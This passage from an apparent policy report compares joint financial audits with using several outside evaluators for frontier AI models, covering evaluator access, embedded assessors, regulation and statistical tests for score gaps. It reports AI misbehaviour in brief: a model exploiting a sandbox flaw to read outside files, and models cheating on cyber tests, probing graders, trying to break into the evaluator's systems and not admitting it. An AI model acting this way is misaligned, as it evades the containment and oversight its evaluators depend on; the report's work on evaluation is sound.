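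Dijkgraaf and colleagues concluded from the literature up to 2021 that joint audits do not improve the technical quality of audits. Besides the Swedish study, the only exception they found was a study of 32 Egyptian companies. The consistency of the results is some evidence against a large effect, because if joint audits prevented a large share of serious errors, at least the better-designed studies should have detected it. But most of these studies use the same weak measure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of studies, and they can't rule out a modest benefit.

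### Whether an equal split works better

*Joint Audits* (Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß, 2018) found that, among large French companies, audits split more equally between the two firms went together with lower quality and higher fees. One might expect the opposite if free-riding were the main problem, because with a more equal split neither firm could leave everything to the other. To judge quality, the study looked at abnormal accruals and at "cosmetic" changes to profits, such as rounding €398 million up to €400 million, which leave unusual patterns in the digits of reported figures.

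According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, they suggested that equal partners may have more trouble coordinating, or that each may rely more on the other. The second explanation fits the earlier example, in which two auditors who each bear half the loss put in less effort than one who bears most of it.

*Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), which covers 347 listed companies in France and Morocco, doesn't confirm the result. In France, how the auditors split the work had no significant relationship with quality, and unbalanced audits cost more than balanced ones. In Morocco, unbalanced audits had lower quality, higher fees and longer delays. Among large companies, the split made little difference to any of these outcomes.

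Both studies used each firm's share of the fees to estimate its share of the work, because companies do not publish hours. This could overstate the work done by a firm with high hourly rates. Haak and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely fees follow work, and that abnormal accruals are a poor way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary business. Because the measures are rough and the results contradict each other, the studies provide little support for any particular ratio. A minimum share can still prevent the extreme case of a lunch auditor.

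Joint audits do seem to waste money when the fees are split very unevenly. Holm and Thinggaard found no general difference in fees between joint and single audits in Danish data from 2005 to 2008, but joint audits in which a small firm received less than a quarter of the fees cost more than an audit by one big firm. Free-riding by the small firm could explain the higher cost, if the big firm had to spend extra time making up for it.

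The evidence on which firms to pair is also mixed. Deng and colleagues' model implies that two big firms should do better than a big firm with a small one. Francis and colleagues found this in French data from 2003, using accruals that raised profits as their measure. Marmousez studied 177 French companies from the same year and found that those with two Big Four auditors were slower to recognise bad news in their accounts. Lobo and colleagues found that when poor performance suggested a company should write down the value of an acquisition, companies with one Big Four auditor and one smaller one were more likely to do so than those with two Big Four auditors.

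Marmousez suggested that two big firms with similar methods and similar reputations to protect tend to rely on each other. If so, similar examiners trust each other too easily, as well as overlooking the same errors. But a larger and more recent study, *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), found mostly no significant differences in quality between six types of auditor pair. It covers 440 companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia from 2014 to 2023. So neither Deng and colleagues' prediction nor its opposite has reliable support.

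### A more direct test of the auditors' behaviour

Company accounts reveal very little about how hard auditors work, so *Who's Watching?* (Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander, 2019) used an experiment. In it, 47 senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm judged whether a company could stay in business. Some worked under joint audit conditions, some expected a review by their own firm, and some expected no review.

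The auditors in the joint-audit group were the least sceptical about the company's survival. Those who expected an internal review were significantly more sceptical than both other groups, according to Dijkgraaf and colleagues. All three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time, so the joint auditors don't seem to have done less work, but they drew a more favourable conclusion. Hoos and colleagues suggest that the joint auditors may have worried less about making a mistake because they could share the blame with another firm.

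This experiment is the best evidence here that a second examiner can weaken the first, because the researchers changed the working conditions and observed the judgements directly. But it covered only one task, with about 16 people in each group, and it measured individual auditors' judgements, not pairs' joint decisions. Two slightly less sceptical auditors could still catch more problems than one, as the earlier calculation for careless evaluators shows.

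In a 2012 study cited by Mazars, Baldauf and Steckel reached a more favourable result with 35 auditors in Austria and Germany. Auditors who used a joint approach agreed with each other more often and came closer to the opinion the researchers expected. Both studies are small, and they differ on whether working with another auditor helps or harms judgement.

Hospitals where two nurses check high-risk medicines could in principle provide a cleaner test of whether paired examiners each do less. Researchers can prepare a wrong dose in a simulation and compare how often a nurse working alone notices it with how often at least one of a pair does. They would know how many errors there were, information that studies of company accounts lack. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be a model with a dangerous-looking ability that its developer had hidden on purpose.

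### What joint audits cost, and who argues for them

Estimates of the extra cost vary widely and tend to suit the interests of whoever makes them. Mazars' *Joint Audit* gives the lowest figure, based on the fee budgets of two large French companies. IFAC, the international federation of professional accountancy bodies, compared French companies with British ones, which had single auditors. Dijkgraaf and colleagues asked audit firms and their clients about the extra cost.

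| Who made the estimate | Extra cost of a joint audit |
|---|---|
| Mazars | 2.5 to 5% |
| Most of the audit firms surveyed | 5 to 20% |
| IFAC, for all but the largest companies | 10 to 28% |
| H3C, citing other sources | 10 to 30% |
| Audit clients interviewed | 20 to 40%, or even 50% |

Mazars has a strong interest in the outcome. Kermiche and Piot, cited by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, found that the French rule allowed Mazars to survive as a large national firm alongside the Big Four. In 2022 Mazars asked the European Commission to require a second firm to review and sign the audits of large listed companies, banks and insurers. Most of the Big Four firms surveyed in France said that joint audits reduce quality, while most of their smaller competitors said they improve it.

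In South Africa, where large banks must have joint audits, the Big Four were more positive about them. Their market share there is also larger in banking than in other sectors. Their opinions on quality therefore seem to depend partly on whether they lose clients under the rule.

The French regulator, H3C, is not neutral either, since it has spent years enforcing and defending the system. It points out that France has had fewer accounting scandals than similar countries, and says that having two auditors helped uncover problems at the media group Vivendi Universal and the perfume retailer Marionnaud. These examples suggest that a second auditor sometimes matters, but they don't show how often a single auditor would have found the same problems. H3C told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that it had not empirically evaluated the effect of joint audits on quality.

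IFAC calls the evidence on joint audits unclear and advises caution. Its members have a financial interest in the question, because companies that need two auditors may stop buying advice from firms they might later want to appoint. Clients, who pay the fees and answer the auditors' questions, generally prefer one auditor. Those interviewed in France were an exception, partly because dropping the second auditor would be hard to explain to investors.

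Some of the disagreement over joint audits is about aims other than quality. Britain's competition authority recommended them in 2019 mainly to help smaller audit firms grow. The audit regulator objected that there was too little evidence that they improve audits. The government then favoured shared audits, in which a smaller firm audits a subsidiary and is liable only for that part. A firm with sole liability for its own work has less reason to free-ride, but it doesn't form a second opinion on the whole company.

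The cost figures for joint audits are also a poor guide to the cost of a second AI assessment. Two audit firms divide the most laborious checks between them, so the extra cost comes mainly from coordination, review and the few tasks that both perform. A second evaluator who tests the whole model separately could cost about as much as the first.

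## How AI models are tested by more than one evaluator today

AI developers currently run most tests of their models themselves and tend to give each outside evaluator a different subject. One organisation might study a model's skill at AI research while another studies cyberattacks. Outside testing therefore resembles a joint audit, in which firms divide the work, more than the double reading of a mammogram, in which two readers examine the same images. Published accounts of recent models include very few cases of two outsiders separately examining the same danger, although this arrangement is the most likely to catch what one evaluator misses.

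### Who tested recent models

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, in-house. It also gives outside evaluators versions of its models with or without safety training, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. The summary of the model's system card names METR as an outside evaluator for AI research and development. On biology, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

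Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 from five of its own cyber benchmarks and from AISI's tests on simulated networks. METR assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, lists AISI's tests of the model under alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

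| Model | Subject | Developer's own tests | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Attacks on a browser and an operating system, plus benchmarks | Irregular |
| Claude Opus 5 | Cyberattacks | Five benchmarks | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research ability | Measures of capability trends | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Alignment | Automated audits of behaviour and other tests | AISI |

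Each row lists one named outside evaluator. Two evaluators tested Astra and Opus 5 for cyberattack capabilities, but in each case the first was the company that wanted to sell the model. METR and AISI divided the testing of Mythos 5.2 between them.

The table may understate the overlap, because governments and developers do not publish every test. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic gave US organisations similar to AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release but, for the first time, left AISI out of its pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident involving AISI's tests, but leaves open whether that was why it excluded AISI. AISI had tested Mythos 5,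 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations.

AISI did test Mythos 5.2, so its exclusion did not last. But a developer that can withhold a model from one evaluator can leave only the other to test it. A rule requiring two evaluators would have to guarantee that both get access to the model.

The best precedent for two outside evaluators testing for the same danger is from 2024, when the US and UK AI safety institutes (now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and AISI) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both institutes examined biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but they published joint reports, so readers got one shared account of each model rather than two separate verdicts. Private evaluators each tested o1 for different risks. OpenAI told the OECD that Apollo Research had tested it for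 scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, while METR had tested its autonomy and ability to do AI research.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that outside assessors would start working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of most of the assignments:

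| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
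| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | How training runs are going, and what is wrong when they go badly | The models' internal activity |

OpenAI has again divided the work among evaluators, but some of their questions overlap. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. If both examine the same run, a disagreement could show that one of them missed something. Apollo and Transluce could also disagree about whether OpenAI's tests would bring out deception.

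This first phase covers the behaviour of models and OpenAI's safeguards, so it doesn't add a second evaluator for cyberattack or biological capabilities. It is also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027.

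In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says the access it has is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

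### What evaluators can see, and for how long

Two evaluators can both have "access" to a model but be able to do very different things with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator gets. The paper combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

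| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts and read answers and raw reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off filters | Train the model further on chosen data; see the probability of each token it produces | Read and change the model's internal state; inspect its safety filters directly |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal test results | Detailed methods behind the internal results | Full internal reports and test transcripts, detailed breakdown of the training data |
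| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or when release depends on the result |

Many evaluators get less access than even the lowest level requires. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the minimum, and Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testing the public version of a model, with its filters on, would not qualify either.

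Charnock and colleagues think that developers could provide Level 2 access today without much risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is a step toward such access, though its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

Results are hard to compare when two evaluators have different access to a model. Suppose the model knows the answers to 80 of 100 hazardous questions, but its safety training makes it refuse 50 of those 80. An evaluator testing the ordinary version would score it 30, and one testing a version that never refuses would score it 80. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the first evaluator was careless.

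Evaluators can also differ in whether they see a model's token probabilities. If a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time, an evaluator who asks it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing that answer. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can get the 10% figure directly, at least for short answers. This doesn't work for long tasks such as breaking into a network, where the model has to take many steps and react to what it finds.

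Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access does not fully replace another. More documents do little to help an evaluator who has no time to read them, and complete information about the training data may still not reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up in the model's internal activity. But deeper access can save some time. For example, token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer runs.

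The same evaluator can reach a fuller view with better access. METR now refers readers of its Mythos 5.2 summary to its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which was better informed, for its broader view. That assessment also covers an early version of Mythos 5.2, under the name "Model 3 Early". Developers give out different versions of a model, so two evaluators may not have tested the same one.

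Reports would be easier to compare if they stated the conditions under which each evaluator worked. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools and scaffold, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. An international network of government institutes has also completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, which AISI expects to make evaluations more comparable. With disclosure, readers could at least see if one evaluator had a week with the ordinary model while the other had a month with an unrestricted one.

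### What evaluators and developers have proposed

In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. They also want no payment to depend on what an evaluator finds.

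The letter's second condition is the most relevant to using more than one evaluator. The signatories ask companies to embed "multiple evaluation organizations across a range of priority risk areas" and let them report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. A company could meet the first part with one evaluator for biology and another for cyberattacks. The second part has much value only if at least two evaluators have studied the same danger, which the signatories do not explicitly ask for.

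They do point to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, including which requests for more access OpenAI declined. AEF-1 would help readers judge each evaluation, but it doesn't specify how many evaluators there should be.

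OpenAI's own principles, also published in September, lean towards dividing the work among assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company expects several assessors to take different parts of its safety cases according to their expertise. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity's risks are under control, and it sets out the evidence, assumptions and remaining uncertainties. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its teams followed the conditions in the case. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

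Dividing a safety case by expertise makes sense when no single organisation understands both virology and network security. But if only one outside evaluator checks each part, a single misjudgement can make the whole case fail.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit justifies. The first is a time-limited audit of one system, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. They consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The second uses more non-public information and looks at the whole company, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. The fourth would involve continuous checking that could rule out serious deception by the company.

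Adding a second evaluator at the first level does not enable either one to check the developer's statements. If a statement is false, one evaluator who could check it would be more useful than two who both relied on it.

Many of the people asking for more outside evaluation would themselves carry it out. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and people from those organisations or their boards also signed or helped to shape the Forum's proposals. Like Mazars's support for joint audits, their support is weaker evidence than support from people with nothing to gain.

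### What the law requires

None of the main rules for frontier AI in the EU, California or New York requires two outside evaluators to assess the same danger.

The EU comes closest to requiring two independent evaluators, but one of the two is the developer. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must have both their own staff and independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, such as large cyberattacks. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

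The Code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels. They interpret the Code as treating 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. They also note that signatories must give evaluators training data, test sets and past results where appropriate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

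New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, has a similar design. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they do not have to hire an outside evaluator.

Some US bills would do more to establish independent verification. The VET AI Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2024, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for it. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in court. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. These bills mainly address who may verify a model and whether verification is compulsory, and none requires a second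 outside verifier for each danger.

Existing rules seem to affect what developers do. Anthropic works with its outside evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote for rules including SB 53 and the EU Code. A requirement for two evaluators could take effect through the same kind of framework.

### Objections to adding a second evaluator

There may not be enough qualified evaluators. Suppose regulators wanted outside tests for four dangers on each of ten major releases a year, and each test took five people about a month. One evaluator per danger would need the equivalent of about 17 full-time staff, and two would need about 33. But Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes 24 person-months, rather than the five assumed here. If every test were that large, two evaluators per danger would need the equivalent of 160 full-time staff, many of them with rare skills in fields such as virology or exploit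 development.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the number of auditors has to grow quickly, and suggest that organisations without enough expertise could subcontract or form consortia in the meantime. This would help cover all the dangers but make independent second opinions harder to find, because experts who might have formed a rival team would be working together. METR already assesses models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so few comparable organisations are left to check its work.

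Developers also worry about security. Charnock and colleagues explain that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, file access logs, and work on the developer's premises, can probably control these risks. Evaluators can also query a model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy.

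A model may be a security risk even if everyone who tests it is honest. During external testing, a partner of Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Each additional test site is another place where containment can fail, which is a good argument for having evaluators work in an environment that the developer runs. But a fault in that environment could then mislead both evaluators.

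A second evaluator need not make outside testing take longer, because both evaluators can work at the same time. A single 20-day test can still delay a release, and the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer describe the final version. A second evaluator would also add some work for the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce that work.

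The most serious objection to requiring a second evaluator is that it may depend on the company being assessed in the same ways as the first does. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

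The assessors have negotiated some protection. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. Apollo can state publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. These rights make interference more visible but do not prevent it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

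### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings. The paper classifies 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

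They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted if the company publicly documented a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A developer might fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid embarrassment or showing attackers where to look. It might also announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. OpenAI says that testing by CAISI and AISI, including work on biological safeguards, led to concrete improvements in its systems. The statement is general and comes from an interested party, but it suggests that some responses would not meet the researchers' definition.

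If companies ignore many findings, a second evaluator is less useful than its detection rate suggests. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 assessments, a second, independent evaluator caught 42 dangers that the first had missed. If developers responded to only 14% of findings, the share with a documented response, they would respond to about 6 of those 42. The true number is probably higher, because companies make some fixes without announcing them and because a finding before release may be harder to ignore than an academic paper about a model already in use. But the same money might do more good if spent on checking whether developers had acted on the first evaluator's findings.

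## What disagreement between evaluators reveals

Two evaluators who test the same model for the same dangerous capability can easily get different scores, because a score depends on how the evaluator runs the test as well as on what the model can do. Often the evaluator with the lower score failed to draw out an ability that the model has. But the difference can have other causes, and sometimes the higher score is wrong.

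### How much the evaluator changes the score

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks with larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. They also let each model submit up to 999 answers to a task instead of one.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Points gained from the larger budget | Points gained from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
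| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures are rough, since they come from only 12 problems. Still, the figures show that no single setting matters on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, two evaluators with very different budgets might get almost the same score, while two who allowed different numbers of submissions could get scores 14 points apart.

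Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it didn't. The more relevant figure depends on the threat. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, but a novice who asks for laboratory advice may have no quick way to check it.

In cybersecurity evaluations, models have performed much better with larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular also saw gains from larger budgets on its own private tasks, so the effect isn't limited to AISI's tasks. On simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and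 required no special skill from the evaluator.

The scaffold can matter about as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold summarised earlier steps, so the model didn't lose track of them during a long task.

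Even routine technical choices can change a score. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that its model's score on one benchmark varied by 23 points depending on which programming interface connected the model to the test. Anthropic describes how a strict memory limit can shut down a test environment when memory use spikes briefly, ending an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Refusals can have a similar effect, as they did on GPT-6 Astra's biology test.

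### What a gap can mean

Suppose a model scores 34% on evaluator A's cyberattack tasks and 52% on evaluator B's. If B's score is valid and the tasks are equally hard, A failed to elicit some of the model's ability. Since valid successes set a lower bound on what the model can do, averaging the two scores and reporting 43% would be a mistake.

Before concluding that A's elicitation failed, the evaluators have to consider other explanations:

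- Chance may have favoured B. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated attacks on realistic networks, found that results varied a lot from one run to the next.
- A and B may have tested different versions of the model, or the same version with different safeguards.
- B's tasks may have been easier. If the verdict depends on a comparison with people, the human baselines may differ as well. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that the available expert scores on one virology test came from a harder format than the one Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
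- The answers to B's tasks may have leaked into the model's training data or onto the web.
- The model may have cheated on B's tasks.
- B's grader may have accepted wrong answers, or A's may have rejected right ones.
- B may have tuned its scaffold on the same tasks that it then used for the test. AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing to avoid this.

Leaked answers, cheating, lenient grading and tuning on the test tasks all make B's score too high, so B's result could be a false alarm.

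### A procedure for finding the cause

The evaluators can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Test whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.
2. Match the model version, safeguards, budget and scoring rules.
3. Audit the transcripts behind the higher score for cheating, leaked answers and grading errors.
4. Exchange scaffolds, so that each evaluator runs its own tasks with the other's software.
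5. Rerun the tests, preferably on new tasks.

The checks that take little effort come first, and they also make the later ones easier to interpret. For example, if the gap disappears once both evaluators use B's budget, A's budget was too small and the evaluators don't need to exchange anything.

### Testing whether the gap exceeds chance

Suppose A and B each drew a separate random sample of 100 tasks from the same pool, and the model completed 34 of A's and 52 of B's. The standard error measures how much the gap between their success rates would typically vary by chance:

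standard error = √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.069

The gap is 18 points, about 2.6 times its standard error. If the two setups were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 to 31.5 points.

With 25 tasks each and the same success rates, the standard error would double and z would fall to 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this problem. Ten attempts at each of 10 tasks give 100 results, but if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest, those results tell the evaluator no more than one attempt at each task would.

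If A and B use the same 100 tasks, they need a paired test, which compares their results task by task. Suppose the results are:

| | B's run succeeded | B's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| A's run succeeded | 30 | 4 |
| A's run failed | 22 | 44 |

The totals are still 34 and 52. The 74 tasks on which A and B got the same result provide no evidence about whose setup was better. Of the other 26, B's setup succeeded on 22 and A's on 4. If the setups were equally good, these 26 would split like coin tosses, so:

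z = (22 − 4) ÷ √(22 + 4) ≈ 3.5

When both evaluators run the same tasks, a gap between their totals is stronger evidence of a real difference than it would be with separate samples, because neither evaluator could have drawn an easier set. The formula for separate samples still allows for that kind of luck, so using it on shared tasks can hide a real difference. For example, suppose A's setup completed 34 tasks and B's completed 42, with 9 tasks that only B's completed and 1 that only A's did. The paired test gives a z of 2.5, while the formula for separate samples gives 1.2.

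B got the higher score, but its setup did not complete the 4 tasks that only A's did. Together the evaluators showed that the model can complete 56 of the 100 tasks, which is a better lower bound on its ability than either score.

A valid success still counts when chance could explain the gap between two evaluators' results. If evaluator B saw one working exploit in 10 attempts and evaluator A saw none, chance could easily explain the difference, but the model can still produce the exploit.

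Differences between evaluators' scores are often small enough to be due to chance. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. But Epoch's version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so the comparison can rule out large discrepancies but not modest ones. When Epoch varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

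### Matching settings and auditing the higher score

A and B may think they tested the same model when they didn't. Developers often revise a model while outsiders are testing it, and the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested gave different results on the simulated industrial attack. Published scores can also change. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra at first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on one test. About three hours later the figure was 78%, and by the next day it was 83%, according to Fortune (2026). An evaluator that had compared its own result with the first figure would have been investigating a gap that shrank when the figure was revised.

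Once the settings match, the evaluators should read the transcripts behind the higher score to check whether the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating in cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat. Models searched the web for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

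Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore uses automated monitoring and also has people read transcripts.

The auditors should also read a sample of A's failures. They may find refusals, correct answers that the grader rejected, or attempts that ran out of tokens while the model was still making progress. Any of these would explain A's lower score without further testing.

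### What exchanging scaffolds would show

Suppose A then runs its tasks with B's scaffold, and B runs its tasks with A's. Each keeps its own tasks, its own access to the model and its own grader. The results depend on what caused the original gap:

| Cause of the gap | A's tasks with B's scaffold | B's tasks with A's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A's scaffold is too weak | about 52% | about 34% |
| B's scaffold makes cheating easier | about 52% | about 34% |
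| B's tasks are easier, or their answers leaked | about 34% | about 52% |
| A has a weaker version of the model, or stricter safeguards | about 34% | about 52% |
| B's grader is more lenient | about 34% | about 52% |
| B tuned its scaffold to its own tasks | about 34% | about 34% |
| Chance | about 43% | about 43% |

If both evaluators get the high score with B's scaffold, A probably failed to elicit the model's full capability, but a scaffold that makes cheating easier would produce the same pattern. B's scaffold might include web access, which could help the model do the work or let it find the answers. Only the audit can distinguish these explanations, so it has to come before the exchange.

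If B still gets the high score after the exchange, the scaffold isn't the cause. The evaluators can't tell from the exchange alone whether the tasks, the model version or the grader is responsible, so it helps to match versions and scoring rules beforehand.

Real gaps between evaluators' results will often have several causes. Suppose evaluator A gets 34% with its own tasks and scaffold, and evaluator B gets 52% with its own. A's tasks give 44% with B's scaffold, and B's tasks give 42% with A's. Switching to B's scaffold adds 10 points on either set of tasks, and switching to B's tasks adds 8 points with either scaffold. So the scaffold accounts for 10 points of the 18-point gap and the tasks for the other 8.

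A final run on new tasks would test whether the better scaffold works beyond the tasks that exposed the difference. The computing would be fairly cheap. At AISI's March 2026 average of around $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Staff time would probably cost more, especially if one scaffold needed a lot of work to run on the other evaluator's tasks.

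If the evaluators still don't find the cause of their disagreement, it would be reasonable to be more suspicious of the model than if they had agreed, as with the women who were dismissed after consensus discussions in Norway.

### When OpenAI and SecureBio tested o3 on virology

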